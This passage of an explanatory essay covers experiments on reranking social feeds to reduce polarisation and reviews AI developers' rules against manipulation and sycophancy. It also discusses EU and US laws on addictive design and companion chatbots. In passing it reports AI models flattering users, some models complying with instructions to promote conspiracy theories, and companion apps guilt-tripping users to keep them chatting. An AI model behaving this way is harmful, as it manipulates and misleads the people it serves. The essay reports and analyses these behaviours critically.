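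| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which is not clearly an improvement.

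This result is statistically fragile. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If the ten outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result as strong as the polarisation finding (p < 0.05) would be about 40%. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop on X. The effect is also about the size of the margin of error in Meta's 2020 experiments, so those experiments could easily have missed it.

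Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5-point reduction with reversing about two and a half years of growth in American polarisation. Measured in standard deviations, it is closer to one year of growth. They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Knowledge of the news didn't increase significantly either, even with the ranking that added news.

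One of these rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted it, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect journalists, politicians and other creators to write more constructively once the ranking rewards it. That is plausible, since people can learn to express outrage when they get likes for it. But creators might instead learn to add words that the software scores as compassionate to hostile posts.

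### Whether profit requires division

If companies already rank posts to maximise use, any other ranking should reduce it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, alternative rankings reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it has no explanation for this. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that the alternative rankings were a respite.

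The X result is good evidence against the claim that a less divisive feed must reduce the time people spend on it, but it doesn't show that the change would cost a company nothing. The researchers measured minutes, not revenue, and use fell on two of the three platforms. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on a platform that earns $200 billion a year from advertising. If revenue fell in proportion to time, losing 22 seconds a day per person would cost about $2.5 billion a year. An executive could reasonably hesitate to pay that for a change of 0.03 SD.

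Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. The "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" rankings caused most of the drop. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had no significant effect on experience and reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" did. It therefore looks like the best candidate for a real platform, although the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart reliably.

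Competition could still discourage a company from adopting it. The public would benefit, but the company alone would lose some use, and a rival with an angrier feed might gain it. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because it changed all three feeds at once for each person and didn't account for rivals such as TikTok. A rule that applied to every large platform would remove the disadvantage, but the government would then be deciding what people see.

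Some members of the team are avoiding that problem by building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. This would leave the choice to users, much as ranking by stated preference would. But the people who choose a calmer feed may be those who need it least.

A fair objection to the rankings themselves is that moral outrage is sometimes justified, and moving it down the page may also bury a protest against a real injustice along with the insults. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a classifier can't reliably distinguish deserved outrage from undeserved. Community Notes leaves more of the judgement to users, though a minority with an unpopular but correct view would do badly under either system.

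### Rules for AI models

A chatbot's developer has to act through training and instructions because there is no feed to rerank. The leading companies' published rules for this differ in what they cover.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic. Its 2025 versions also prohibit content crafted to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allow ordinary political persuasion. In its advertising principles, the company also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

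Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people, exploit their psychological weaknesses, or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test detects hidden influence but misses open manipulation, such as a father making his daughter feel guilty about visiting New York, so the separate rule against exploiting weaknesses matters.

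Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI mainly restricts users, for example by banning impersonation meant to deceive. Google's strongest commitments on manipulation are in Google DeepMind's risk framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025. The threshold for this capability concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.

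OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a category of risk, but in April 2025 the company removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models and users. Anthropic's framework has concentrated on weapons and automated AI research. All three companies have nevertheless signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

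### Who tests these rules

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Google DeepMind ran experiments on manipulation, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found some sycophancy in nearly all of them.

Independent researchers can test what a model does in conversation, and their results show why written rules aren't enough. Costello and colleagues told newer models from four companies to promote conspiracy theories, and only OpenAI had a model that mostly refused. Developers can take low-cost measures, such as instructing a model to use only accurate arguments.

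Promises about engagement are much harder to check, because they also depend on how a company chooses between versions of a model. An outside auditor would need to see which metrics the company used to choose, and how the chosen version behaved with the users most attached to it.

These rules don't apply to a campaign that runs its own open model, so a careful company can protect only its own customers from persuasive AI.

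### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
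3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again only if significant harm is likely. A chatbot that invents a deadline to push a person in debt into a ruinous loan could well meet either test.

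Most of the manipulation researchers have measured would be much harder to prosecute. The companion app's "one more thing" kept people for an extra minute or two, which does nobody significant harm in a single evening. Months of such evenings might, but a regulator would have to show that the harm came from the replies rather than from the loneliness that led the person to the app. The third condition requires knowing what someone would have done without the influence. Researchers can estimate this for a group of people by comparing them with a control group, but not for one customer.

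The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply when a model has learned a tactic from users' ratings and nobody chose it. According to a recital in the Act, the company need not have intended the harm, but it is less clear who must have intended the technique. Klenk's definition doesn't require intent, so it would cover these cases, but it is probably too broad for a court to base a fine on.

### Europe's cases against addictive design

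The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets the European Commission act without proving that a particular person was manipulated. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over features such as infinite scroll, which it said could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July, the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

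A second case against TikTok, announced on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected this finding too, calling it "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). Such findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

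Banning individual features may not achieve much by itself. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models based on engagement. If so, a company banned from using infinite scroll still has a strong incentive to find a substitute.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The DSA's similar ban covers only online platforms and has large exceptions, but this one would apply to every business with an online interface. The Commission could also add designs to a blacklist without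 needing a new law.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This could matter because consumer law has mostly protected people's money. Under this definition, a regulator could challenge a design that manipulates people into staying online, even if they never buy anything. That might include a chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. A leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026).

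Users would also get a right to switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this lets the reflective self decide before the impulsive self is absorbed in the feed.

The proposal has critics on both sides. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. It argues that by the same reasoning a gripping book or television series could count as addictive. ITIF is right that the disorder isn't recognised, but a regulator doesn't need a diagnosis to test a feature. It could require a company to switch the feature off for a random group of users and ask both groups some weeks later whether they were happy with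 the time they had spent. A gripping book would probably pass a similar test, because its readers would tend to be happy with the time they spent on it.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the proposal from the other direction, for leaving too much work to users. An off switch does little for people who never find it, and companies are good at hiding such settings. Turning the feature off by default would help these people, but people who like it would no longer get it automatically. The large companies would prefer no new law. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing rules already cover these harms, according to Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Legislators and consumer groups accuse the Commission of failing to enforce the rules it has (Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier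 to switch off*).

### Protecting children from dependent relationships

Legislators have been more willing to restrict chatbots for children. The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would require providers of companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that no single message has to look harmful. A companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday and promises always to be there may comfort the child the first time, but may do damage if this continues for six months.

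The proposal would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, with an exception for safety. Without that exception, a chatbot could respond to a child without taking into account that the child had talked about suicide the night before. The restriction would make it harder for a model to identify users who are susceptible to flattery, though Williams and colleagues' model could identify them from cues within one conversation. Roeingh also notes that the article doesn't expressly cover training, the source of much of the behaviour.

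California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI system if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. People can sue for violations. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewards designed to increase engagement. New York has required a suicide procedure and regular reminders since November 2025. Neither law forbids a companion from pleading with an adult to stay.

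### American feed laws and free speech

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define these feeds mainly by their use of personal data to choose posts, so the usual alternative is a feed of accounts the child follows. This may reduce time online, but there is less reason to expect it to improve the information children see, because the chronological feed in the Facebook experiment contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

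In the United States, laws about feeds must also be compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's feed law stand against a general challenge, partly because whether a platform's algorithm is expressive depends on how it works.

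A company that ranks content purely by predicted clicks may have a weaker free speech claim than one that ranks by compassion or agreement across parties (bridging), because the second company is applying its own standards. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require bridging.

Lawsuits over product design are another way to change the incentives. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over features such as infinite scroll instead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that their platforms had harmed her as a child. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the prospect of thousands of similar claims gives companies a financial reason to change their designs. Chatbot companies face similar suits. In May 2025,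 a federal judge in Florida let a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Why labels are a weak substitute

Disclosure raises fewer free-speech problems than a ban, which makes it attractive to legislators. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. But disclosing AI authorship or microtargeting did little to protect people in experiments by Gallegos, Carrella and their colleagues, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

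These results make sense, because a "made by AI" label gives a reader almost no evidence about whether a claim is true. A dishonest publisher can also leave the label off, and readers who rely on labels may then trust the post. On companion apps, users already know they are talking to software, so a reminder every three hours adds nothing new and doesn't remove the pressure to stay.

A Community Note is more useful because it gives the reader a reason to doubt a particular claim. But it depends on volunteers noticing the post and agreeing about it, and nobody can attach a note to a private chatbot conversation.
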